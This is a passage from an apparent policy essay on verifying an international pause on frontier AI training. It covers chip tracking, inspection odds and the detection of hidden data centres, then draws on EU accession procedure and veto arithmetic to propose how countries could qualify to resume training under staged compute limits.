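Infrastructure-based methods build the check into the chips or the wiring. One of the simplest relies on a difference between training and inference (running a finished model). Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a text model that answers questions sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything outside. A group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code, though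 inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added a cable. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also uses bandwidth limits to separate inference from training.

Other versions need new hardware. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. A reply can't travel faster than light, so its delay limits how far away the chip can be. Anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could fake the location. A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. The enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one form of this in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

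Export controls may bring some of these tools into use sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that could be in place within about a year to show where a chip is, who is using it and for what. US officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, which could later help monitor an AI agreement. But export controls mostly target smugglers and front companies, and a government cheating on a pause would have more money and better engineers than they do.

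Most published judgements are cautious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), set out six layers of verification and note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin School, July 2025), assess several kinds of agreement. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose checking hardware in every data centre and a shared data centre that both sides have verified.

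Harack and colleagues' "yes" deserves some weight because they assumed difficult conditions, including fast progress in algorithms, efficient training spread over many small sites, and military secrets on the machines. But that answer depends on five years of serious work. On 1 December 2026 David (in Somerville), who doesn't claim to be an expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools still weren't ready to deploy.

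| Claim | What verifiers can do now | What needs research |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the country reported them | Visit, count them and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| A declared site isn't doing a large training run | Cut the power, or watch closely with wide access | Rerunning work in a trusted data centre, secure processors on each chip |
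| The model under test is the one in use | Basic checks, weak against a determined state | Chips secure enough to protect both sides' secrets |
| An AI system has a given safety property | Very little | Better tests, as well as all of the above |

Under the MIRI draft, owners must power off any chips that checks can't give enough assurance about, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This method needs no new research. David therefore expects that a pause agreed today would mean shutting down data centres until better tools allow them to restart. A pause could work that way for a while, at enormous cost. But the method wouldn't work for a country that had qualified to resume training, because the country would be permitted to run its chips. Resuming training would therefore need the better tools more than the pause did.

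### What random inspections would catch

Suppose a country has declared 200 data centres and one of them is carrying out a forbidden run. Inspectors who choose 40 at random have a 20 percent chance of visiting it. If they draw a new 40 from the full list each time, they have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of missing it five times in a row, and so a 67 percent chance of finding it.

These figures assume that the list of sites is complete, that inspectors who visit the site doing the training always notice it, and that the run continues through all five rounds. If inspectors notice only half the time, the chance of catching the run over five rounds falls to 41 percent. The timing assumption is the weakest. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasts 29 days, so inspectors would have to start a new round every six days to fit in five. If the rounds were three months apart, the chance that one fell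 during the run would be roughly one in three, and the overall chance of catching it would be about 6 percent.

Inspectors had better odds in the earlier example of the nuclear store because the government had to tamper with ten of the 200 containers, whereas someone training a model needs only one site. If the operators split the run across ten of the 200 sites, one round of inspections would have about a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, but an inspector would have to recognise a tenth of a training run on sight.

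Inspection visits seem more useful for checking the cameras, seals and registers that keep a record between visits than for covering every site. Inspectors could cover the whole list in five rounds of 40 by never repeating a site, but each operator would then know, once visited, that no inspector would return until the next cycle.

### Looking for sites nobody declared

None of these methods would find a data centre missing from the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope". Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for governing AI internationally and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites. They argue that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden ones.

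The biggest sites would be very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch finds sites like these in satellite images, building permits and company documents, without any government's help.

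Satellites can also find much smaller sites, down to about 10,000 H100s, because the chips give off so much heat. Such a site fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building stands out. A program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

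The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site and the time a site of that size would need to finish a training run at 40 percent utilisation. The power figure for the largest size is scaled up from theirs.

| H100s | Power | What gives the site away | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |
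| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling equipment on a far larger scale | 7 hours | 29 days |

If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, satellites can detect the sites that could exceed it in a reasonable time, unless someone hides them well. Satellites aren't enough for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in a month. The four proposals with firm limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set them between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

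Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories also draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. The world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, by an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several hidden sites, each with around 5,000 chips, work together on one large run. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Epoch added that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, or how much.

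Outside estimates are also imprecise. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. The 8,000 H100-equivalents removed from the estimate could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four days.

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips and use the search for secret data centers as a supplement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million or so were in Chinese hands, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound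 on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000. They also acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites, but a government would find it hard to base a public finding on evidence it couldn't show.

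### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Inspectors learn much less from finding 10,000 undeclared chips than from finding an undeclared uranium enrichment plant. Enriching uranium to weapons grade has few peaceful purposes, but the same chips can train a frontier model, serve a chatbot or forecast the weather. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces for uranium particles to detect past enrichment, and there is no equivalent test for chips. Once the operator clears a chip's memory, inspectors can't tell from the chip what it computed last month unless someone was keeping records at the time.

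Better algorithms also keep cutting the compute needed to train a given model, whereas a bomb will always need about the same amount of plutonium. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, with a training run of the same length. Satellites could see a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 370. A finding that a country had no hidden site above 10 MW would therefore go out of date even if no one broke a rule, and the assessing body would have to keep lowering the size it searched for.

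Inspection also exposes more in a data centre than in a nuclear store. An inspector counting fuel rods learns little that a state would want to keep from its rivals, but one who can read a data centre's memory could copy a company's most valuable model or see what an intelligence agency was asking it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. It is the main reason proof-based methods matter, since inspectors with unlimited access could do without most of them.

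In other ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries mine uranium, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. If they are right, inspectors would mostly need to search for hidden sites once, at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

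This works best for countries that import their chips, but China also makes its own, and its Horinger site runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so the Chinese supply is still small by American standards. But it could grow, and inspectors could track it only from inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

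## Deciding who judges and how they vote

Inspectors can report that a country's chip register is accurate and that satellites found no hidden site above 10 megawatts, but somebody still has to decide whether those findings are enough for the country to resume frontier training. In the invented application described earlier, one body assesses the country and another decides.

Separating the examination from the vote makes it harder to disguise a political refusal as a technical one. If the same diplomats do both, a government that wants to hold back a rival can find fault with the rival's regulator, and outsiders can't tell whether the fault is real. Once a separate body has published its findings, a government that votes against them would be expected to explain why. The IAEA usually makes no separate decision, since its Board only takes note of the agency's conclusions. The European Union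 separates the two jobs when it admits new members, and has done so for long enough to show what goes wrong.

### How a country joins the European Union

A country that wants to join the EU must meet the Copenhagen criteria, which EU leaders adopted in 1993. It needs stable democratic institutions that protect the rule of law, human rights and minorities. It also needs a functioning market economy and the ability to apply the acquis, the whole body of EU law. The criteria also mention the EU's capacity to absorb new members. A candidate can't control that capacity, so this criterion loosely resembles the shared conditions in an AI pause.

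These criteria are too broad to test directly, so the EU divides the acquis into 35 negotiating chapters on subjects such as taxation, food safety and public procurement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, compares the candidate's laws with 33 of them, a step called screening. The other two cover EU institutions and leftover matters. Since 2020 the EU has grouped the chapters into six clusters. The "fundamentals" cluster, which covers courts, basic rights and public administration, opens first and closes last, so a candidate can't complete negotiations through progress in other areas alone.

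Benchmarks are the conditions a candidate must meet before it can take the next step. It must meet opening benchmarks before talks on a cluster begin, and North Macedonia's include a plan for reforming its public administration. Interim benchmarks apply partway through the chapters on the rule of law. Closing benchmarks must be met before the two sides provisionally close a chapter. The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) explains that no chapter is final until the two sides agree on all of them, and that the EU can go back to one if necessary. Under a similar rule, AI reviewers could accept a country's chip register early on and reopen the question if a later visit found unlisted chips.

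Each autumn the Commission reports on every candidate and recommends next steps. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then decides, and in practice every member has to agree to every step. Once all the chapters are closed, the Council must approve the terms of entry unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and each member state must ratify the accession treaty.

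The European Commission has its own stake in the result. Its *2025 Communication on EU enlargement policy* (2025) describes the process as strict, fair and merit-based, and also calls enlargement "a key geopolitical tool". An assessor who wants candidates to succeed will probably give them the benefit of the doubt. A body assessing countries for AI training could lean the same way if its budget grew with the number of qualified countries, or the opposite way if its founders hired mostly people who thought no country should resume.

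### Where the candidates stand in December 2026

| Country | Position at the start of December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | Closing the last eight, then the accession treaty |
| Albania | All six clusters open, some chapters closed | Closing benchmarks |
| Moldova | 24 of 33 chapters open | A vote on the last two clusters |
| Ukraine | 24 of 33 chapters open | The same vote, and laws on courts and corruption |
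| North Macedonia | No cluster open | A change to its constitution |

Montenegro began negotiating to join the EU in 2012 and had provisionally closed seven chapters by November 2025. It closed 18 more in the following year. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister whose government chairs the Council, thinks Montenegro can realistically finish by the end of December. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) reports that work on the accession treaty is well under way. Montenegro may have reformed much faster once membership looked close, or the EU may have become easier to satisfy after Russia invaded Ukraine. The number of closed chapters doesn't show which happened, and both probably did to some extent.

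A decision can come long after the assessment behind it, as it did in Ukraine's and Moldova's bids to join the EU. By November 2025 the European Commission had judged three clusters ready to open for both countries. Hungary was blocking Ukraine, and Moldova had to wait too because its bid was moving in step with Ukraine's. The members agreed to open the first cluster only in June 2026, after two years without progress, The Irish Times reported in *All EU members agree to open accession talks for Ukraine and Moldova* (2026). In October, Hungary dropped its remaining reluctance and ambassadors from all 27 members approved the paperwork for two more clusters, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026).

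The Commission now considers both Moldova and Ukraine ready to open all the remaining parts of their accession talks, and it published a roadmap for each in November. Ukraine's roadmap gives no joining date and depends on court and anti-corruption reforms that its parliament must pass during a war (Zoria, 2026, *Brussels’ new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Russia-attacked Ukraine*).

### When conditions change a country

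Political scientists have studied for two decades why some candidates reform and others don't. The best-known account is Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier's external incentives model, which *Reform Without Transformation* (2025) applies to six Western Balkan countries. In the model, a government complies if the reward outweighs the political harm it would suffer at home. Clear demands and large, prompt rewards make compliance more likely. The promise must also be credible, meaning that a country gets the reward if and only if it complies. When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reviewed the evidence again in 2019, they called credibility "the only condition showing full correspondence with the pattern of compliance".

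The model fits the countries of Central and Eastern Europe that joined in 2004. The EU gave them fairly precise rules and kept its promises, and they had no better alternative to joining. The EU told the Western Balkan countries in 2003 that their future lay in the EU, but most of them are still waiting to join. Like them, earlier candidates had corrupt officials, weak courts and bitter disputes with neighbours. *Reform Without Transformation* therefore puts more weight on the EU's wavering commitment, while accepting that Western Balkan governments also have more to lose at home from reform.

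Leaders who stay in power by handing out jobs and contracts have a lot to lose from independent courts. If they doubt that their country will ever be admitted to the EU, it makes sense for them to pass the laws that don't threaten them, delay the ones that do, and enforce both weakly. The country usually ends up with laws that look European and prosecutors who leave ministers alone. An AI review would meet the same behaviour, most likely in the defence ministry, which has the most to lose from letting foreigners count its chips.

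Conditions also lose their force when the judges overlook a failure. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 although they lagged well behind the 2004 entrants on corruption and the rule of law. The EU was worried about instability in Kosovo and Russian influence in Bulgaria, and it preferred admitting imperfect members to leaving them outside. Later candidates could see that the EU would relax its standards for the sake of security. Schimmelfennig has since argued that the war in Ukraine similarly makes the promise of membership more believable and the threat to withhold it less believable. The United States would surely press for the approval of an ally with a promising AI company, and China would do the same for a friendly country.

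This research is limited by the small number of countries it covers. Many Central European governments also wanted to rebuild their institutions on Western lines anyway, so the EU's conditions may get credit for reforms that would have happened without them. Hungary and Poland backslid after joining, which suggests that a government may keep up its reforms only until the reward arrives. *Reform Without Transformation* is a qualitative comparison and can't separate the effect of a weak promise from the effect of entrenched local elites.

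The paper observes that the 2004 candidates moved largely as a group, which helped the slower ones catch up, whereas the Balkan countries compete on separate tracks. Restarting country by country would also put countries on separate tracks. This rewards the fastest reformer, as Montenegro's year shows, but a country that falls far behind may stop trying. Serbia made no substantive progress in the past year and last opened a cluster in December 2021.

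Conditionality also requires a candidate that depends on the club far more than the club depends on it. Like Belfield's proposed chip ban, it would therefore work much better on a middle-sized country than on the United States or China. A middle-sized country could also receive the reward within a year or two, and most of the burden would fall on one company and a ministry.

### One sentence in a constitution

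North Macedonia has been trying to join the EU for two decades. Greece blocked it because the country was then called Macedonia, also the name of a Greek region. The two governments settled this in 2018, and the country changed its name. In 2020 the EU's members agreed in principle to open talks. Bulgaria then objected because of a dispute over history, language and identity. Under a compromise in July 2022, North Macedonia agreed to amend its constitution to mention citizens who belong to other peoples, such as Bulgarians.

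It still hasn't done so, and Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026) sums up the result as one sentence in the constitution and six years of blockade. Bulgaria can fairly reply that the Copenhagen criteria include the protection of minorities. But it also denies that Macedonian is a separate language, a question that no chapter of EU law covers. In Republika English's *Siljanovska* (2026), North Macedonia's president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, complains that the boundary between membership criteria and bilateral politics is unclear, and that there is no sufficient guarantee that meeting the agreed conditions will bring progress. North Macedonia changed its name for one neighbour and then met a veto from another, so it has some reason to wonder what the next demand will be.

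In September the prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, offered to pass the amendment on condition that it take effect only after every member had ratified his country's accession, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). Each side has a sound reason to insist that the other go first. By amending its constitution first, North Macedonia would give up its only leverage, while Bulgaria would keep its veto until accession. Bulgaria would lose that veto once North Macedonia joined, and would then have no reliable legal way to hold it to the bargain.

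In an AI regime, a government might vote against an applicant because of a quarrel over Taiwan, tariffs or an arrested spy. To limit this, the founding agreement could require any government that votes no to name the published test the applicant has failed, and let the assessing body rule on whether the objection belongs under that test. A determined government would still find a test to cite, but it would have to argue its case on a subject the assessors know better, and it could no longer demand a change to something the tests don't mention.

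### The arithmetic of vetoes

A veto does more damage when members can use it often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 27 members blocks any given step with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The step passes only if nobody blocks it:

0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76

The chance of getting through ten steps in a row is:

0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 0.07

Even if every member agrees 99 times out of 100, the candidate has only about a 7 percent chance of passing ten steps without a block. The members can vote again after a block. If they wait six months before each new vote, the candidate will on average face about three blocks over the ten steps and lose about 19 months.

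The weakest assumption is that votes are independent, since a government like Bulgaria's doesn't vote at random. A government with a grievance will object every time, while one without a grievance may not object for years. The calculation therefore understates the chances of a candidate like Albania and greatly overstates North Macedonia's. More members and more votes still create more chances for a grievance to arise, and many governments will change during a ten-year negotiation.

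If blocking a step took four members instead of one, a block would happen about once in 7,000 votes under the same assumptions.

An AI agreement might have only two vetoes, as in the MIRI draft, where the United States and China each hold one. But rivals are more likely to object than EU partners. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of blocking any given step, an applicant would pass a single step 81 percent of the time and ten in a row about 12 percent of the time. Two wary rivals would therefore obstruct an applicant nearly as much as 27 friendly EU governments. The agreement's designers can't do much about this wariness, but they can choose how many votes to hold. If the assessing body handled every earlier step and the two countries voted only at the end, the applicant would have an 81 percent chance of avoiding a veto.

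Mistakes can also do more harm in frontier training. A member that wrongly blocks Ukraine only delays Ukraine, but a council that wrongly approves a country whose regulator can't stop a dangerous run may expose people everywhere to harm. That is a good reason for a strict final vote, but a much weaker reason to allow a veto over opening a file, because nobody trains anything at that stage. Unfair blocks at early stages also create a safety risk, since a state that expects them may leave the agreement or train in secret.

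### How unanimity spread to small steps

The EU's treaties don't require most of these vetoes. According to IEP Berlin's *A Europe that Acts* (2026), the treaties require unanimity in the Council only on the membership application and the final terms of entry. They don't cover the steps in between, and the Council's ordinary rule is a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 members with at least 65 percent of the population. Members grew more cautious after the large enlargement of 2004 and made a habit of deciding everything by consensus, including technical steps. Grouping the chapters into clusters in 2020 reduced the number of votes, but any member can still veto each one.

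Nikola Dimitrov, one of the paper's two authors, was North Macedonia's foreign minister from 2017 to 2020, so he has more reason than most to dislike vetoes, but the legal argument doesn't depend on his experience. The paper sets out four ways to limit the veto, all of which would keep unanimity at the beginning and the end.

| Model | Steps that a majority would decide | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
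| Full | Everything in between | 15 of 27 members, with 65% of the population |
| Consensus-like | Everything in between | 20 of 27 members, and four can block |
| "Dutch" | Everything in between except closing the fundamentals chapters | 20 of 27 members, with 65% of the population |
| Lite | Opening clusters and setting opening benchmarks | 15 of 27 members, with 65% of the population |

The model is called "Dutch" because of the Netherlands' reputation for strictness about the rule of law, but the Dutch government has not endorsed it. In the consensus-like version, if any four members can block a decision, 24 would have to go along with it, so the requirement for 20 would hardly ever matter. IEP Berlin applies all four models to Hungary's refusal to open the first cluster with Ukraine. The step would have passed under every model, since the other 26 members make up 96.3 percent of the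 states and 97.9 percent of the population.

Governments that want to keep the veto worry about being outvoted on a candidate that isn't ready, and some value the leverage it gives them over a neighbour. The paper argues that a government with a reasonable objection would find enough allies to block a step, because EU members tend to support one another. It also argues that an absolute veto encourages extreme demands and produces settlements that don't last. Both points are plausible, and North Macedonia's experience supports the one about extreme demands. But removing the veto would require a unanimous vote, including the votes of the governments that use it most.

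A new AI agreement would avoid that problem, since its drafters could write the voting rule before any government held a veto. But the two governments whose signatures mattered most would probably ask for vetoes during drafting.

The EU already makes it easier for members to punish candidate countries than to reward them. Montenegro's negotiating rules allow a qualified majority to act against backsliding. Moldova's use a reverse majority, under which a proposed penalty stands unless a qualified majority votes it down. IEP Berlin considers this inconsistent and wants majorities to be able to reward progress as well. That is a fair point about EU membership, but the imbalance seems right for frontier training. Stopping a run by mistake wastes money, while permitting one by mistake could do far more harm.

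### Five possible judges

An AI agreement could assign the judging to an international secretariat, the member governments, visiting officials from other countries, a network of AI safety institutes, or the United States and China acting for each other. A good judge would know enough to understand the evidence, have little to gain from the answer, and be acceptable to the states it judged. The grades below are rough.

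| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Good, if it can hire | Fairly good | Good among smaller states, doubtful in Washington and Beijing |
| Vote of member governments | Poor | Poor | Good among governments that have a vote |
| Peer review | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Good on models, weaker on institutions | Mixed | Good among its members, poor in China |
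| US–China mutual recognition | Good | Strong suspicion of each other, no duty to anyone else | Good in both capitals, poor elsewhere |

A technical secretariat modelled on the IAEA's would have permanent staff who answered to the organisation and could compare countries. The IAEA's dispute with Russia over tailored inspections shows that a secretariat needs published criteria. Its greatest difficulty would be recruitment. Like a national regulator, it would compete with AI companies for engineers, and a Chinese or American laboratory would worry about where an inspector planned to work next. It could borrow staff from national governments, but that would make it somewhat less independent.

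Member governments can sensibly vote on whether a country qualifies, but they are poorly suited to assessing the evidence. Ministers don't read training logs, and their votes reflect alliances, trade and public opinion at home. Those influences are tolerable when someone else has already established the facts. The EU's procedure works best when the Council follows the Commission's findings or explains why it departs from them.

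The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the money laundering body whose reviews served as a model for the tests, uses peer review. Specialists from other governments and international bodies study a country's laws, visit it, and write a report that the whole membership discusses before adopting. The FATF published its review of the United States in 2016 and of China in 2019, so both countries have already let outsiders judge how well their institutions work. The United States received the lowest available grade for knowing who really owns companies. Under that pressure, Congress passed a disclosure law four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

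Reviewers from other governments also know that their own country will be reviewed. Some will be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment, and others will settle scores. Money laundering reviews seldom touch anything a government considers vital to its security, so the FATF's good record of cooperation may not carry over to data centres that do military work.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Above the threshold, a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee mandatory audits of developers' models, information security and governance. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

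Much of the relevant expertise outside the companies is in these institutes, and several had tested frontier models before release. They know much less about whether a regulator is independent or a chip register is complete, so a network would need accountants and lawyers for those questions. Their governments would be applying, so an institute couldn't review its own country. The international network that governments launched in November 2024 had ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. China would be unlikely to accept a verdict from that group without being a member.

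Under mutual recognition, the United States and China would each accept the findings of the other's regulator, with enough inspection to satisfy both. The strategic arms treaties come closest to a precedent. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and no outside body judged the results. Each side had strong reasons to catch the other cheating, which can be better than neutrality. But missiles are easier to count than training runs are to classify, and arms inspectors didn't have to decide whether the other side's regulator was competent. Other countries would also have to trust both governments' findings.

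The most promising combination of these arrangements is probably a secretariat that assesses countries using staff on loan from safety institutes, tests results the way the FATF does, and reports to a council of governments that votes once. The council would then have to justify its vote against a published assessment written by people who had no vote.

### When the judges are also the applicants

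The countries that judge applicants to the EU are already members, so Germany can assess Albania's courts without worrying that Albania will block an application of its own. In the first round of an AI regime, no country would have qualified yet. The United States and China would sit on the deciding body, very likely with vetoes, while it was also judging their own applications.

The American or Chinese government might refuse to approve the other in order to keep a lead or prevent one. A less obvious danger is that they might approve each other when they shouldn't. In a hypothetical case, the assessing body finds that the American regulator can't stop a training run at a defence laboratory, and that the Chinese regulator can't stop one at an army data centre. Each government could fairly refuse the other, but both want to restart training and have their own fault ignored, so they exchange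 approvals. The unanimous vote looks like successful cooperation, but neither regulator can yet stop a military training run.

Barring states from voting on their own applications is an obvious start, but on its own it makes matters worse because it gives the main rival the deciding vote. The deciding body could instead consider both rivals' applications on the same day, using separate reports, and approve both or neither. A government that blocked its rival would then also block itself, so neither could use the vote to get ahead. But this would also make it easier for the two to trade approvals.

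To prevent the exchange, the agreement could bar governments from approving a state that the assessors had failed, while still letting them refuse one that had passed. The EU has no such rule, and having one might have kept Bulgaria and Romania out for longer. The drawback is that states would have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or replace the assessors. Both powers would fight over who ran the secretariat, so the director would need a long fixed term and some protection from dismissal.

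The agreement could also limit how long a veto lasts. A veto might lapse after six months unless the assessors confirmed the fault it was based on. A great power might accept this more readily than losing its veto, since it could still delay approval and have time to argue its case.

None of these rules would stop a government from leaving if it wanted to. They would help most when the US or Chinese government was divided and the people who wanted to comply needed an argument against those who didn't. Both governments may instead prefer to judge everyone else and exempt themselves, which would leave the same gap as in the nuclear regime, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are exempt from the IAEA's broader conclusion.

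### States with no frontier industry

Countries with no company able to train a frontier model would share the danger from a restart but get no permission to train. An EU candidate adopts thousands of rules it had no vote on, but it expects to vote on later ones once it joins. A country with no AI company couldn't expect to gain a vote that way.

There is a good case for giving these countries real weight in the vote, because they have no head start to protect and would be less tempted by an exchange of approvals between the two leaders. If any four members could block an approval, for instance, four worried governments could insist that the military laboratories in the invented case come under a regulator first.

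Countries other than the United States and China would not be neutral judges either. Many depend on one of those two for arms, loans or access to models, and either could pressure them before the vote. Some would want training to resume quickly because they hope for cheaper medicine or better schools. Few could check a technical report without help, so they would need advisers paid from the common budget.

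The nuclear system shows how states without a technology react to a permanent division between countries that may have it and countries that may not. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration that the five recognised powers had kept theirs for so long. They easily had the votes, but they could not make the nuclear-armed states comply, and none of those states has joined the treaty.

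Other countries' influence over an AI regime would depend on what the leading states needed from them. A few, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, have the leverage over chips that Friedman describes. Others could help trace chips, or sign an agreement that the two powers wanted to present as global. They might not get a vote that counts. The two powers would give up less by letting them read the full assessment reports, and this access would still be useful. A government that knew an applicant had failed to protect its model weights from theft, for example, could keep that applicant's models out of its own hospitals and power grid.

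## Setting what a qualified country may do

The council can approve an applicant to resume training within limits. In the hypothetical application described earlier, the state could train models with up to 10²⁶ FLOP, at three sites, for two years. The council could change any of those terms and also limit what companies do with a finished model. Starting with tight limits lets a state show that its regulator works while a mistake couldn't do much harm.

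### Early access to the EU

The EU has started to treat candidates this way. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said in August 2026 that the EU must move away from an "all or nothing" logic (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Kos sets out new path for EU enlargement*). Under the policy of gradual integration, a candidate gets some benefits of membership early, such as access to part of the single market. The EU can withdraw them if the candidate stops meeting the conditions.

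The results so far are modest. Ukraine and Moldova joined the EU's free roaming area on 1 January 2026, so their citizens can use their phones in the EU at home rates. Montenegro and Albania joined the Single Euro Payments Area in November 2024 and North Macedonia in March 2025, according to the Jacques Delors Institute's *Gradual accession to the EU*. The area makes euro transfers between countries work like domestic ones. By June 2026 the EU had paid the Western Balkans €673.6 million for reforms and investment, EUbusiness reported. But travellers from that region still depend on a voluntary deal between telecoms companies for cheaper data, according to Agence Europe's *Austria and four other countries call on Commission to set out options*, and talks on free roaming opened only this autumn (The New Union Post, *The EU is negotiating free roaming with the Western Balkans*, 2026). Kos called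 the early benefits positive but "not enough".

The slow start was partly because nobody had worked out the stages. Lippert, von Ondarza and Seebass (2026), in *EU Enlargement*, point out that EU leaders adopted gradual integration in 2023 without guidelines for putting it into practice. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a model that gives a candidate access to more EU programmes as it meets the requirements of each negotiating chapter. Discussions with the candidates are expected to begin in early 2027, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen vil give kandidatlande gradvis adgang til EU-goder* (2026). An AI agreement should list its stages before the first country applies, or that country's negotiations will set them for all later applicants.

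Anghel (2026), in *Enlargement*, wants the EU to attach joint audits, published compliance rates and automatic suspension to every early benefit, and to restore the benefit once the country proves it has fixed the fault. She hoped the EU would suspend at least one benefit by the end of 2026 to show that the threat was real. Her scheme would suit frontier training, except that suspension undoes much less there. Ending free roaming removes the benefit entirely, but a state keeps the models it has already trained when a council ends its permission to train. Each stage should therefore allow only what other countries could accept if the decision to permit it turned out to be wrong.

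The EU's experience also suggests two mistakes to avoid. The first is to make benefits depend on political support. A 2025 document from the Council of the EU ties the benefits of gradual integration to support for the EU's foreign policy as well as to reform. Similar terms in an AI agreement would let the United States or China reward its allies with higher training limits. The second mistake is to stop checking once a country reaches the final stage. Lippert and colleagues note that the EU loses influence over a country after it joins, and that the special monitoring of Romania and Bulgaria, which lasted until 2023, wasn't particularly effective. Permission to train should therefore expire at every stage, including the last, so that the state has to keep qualifying.

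### A ceiling that rises with a clean record

The simplest way to stage permission is to cap the size of training runs and raise the cap as the state builds a clean record. A clean record might mean two years in which inspectors found no unreported run, the regulator reported every serious incident on time, and no site turned inspectors away. If the caps were 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a site with 100,000 chips would finish runs of those sizes in about three days, 29 days and nine and a half months, on the assumptions used earlier.

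Developers trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before any pause, so training under the lowest of these ceilings would do little to advance the frontier. It would still give the regulator, the inspectors and the company useful practice in handling a real training run together.

Before each increase, the council would also have to confirm that the shared condition held for the next ceiling. A state with a perfect record might wait years for that confirmation.

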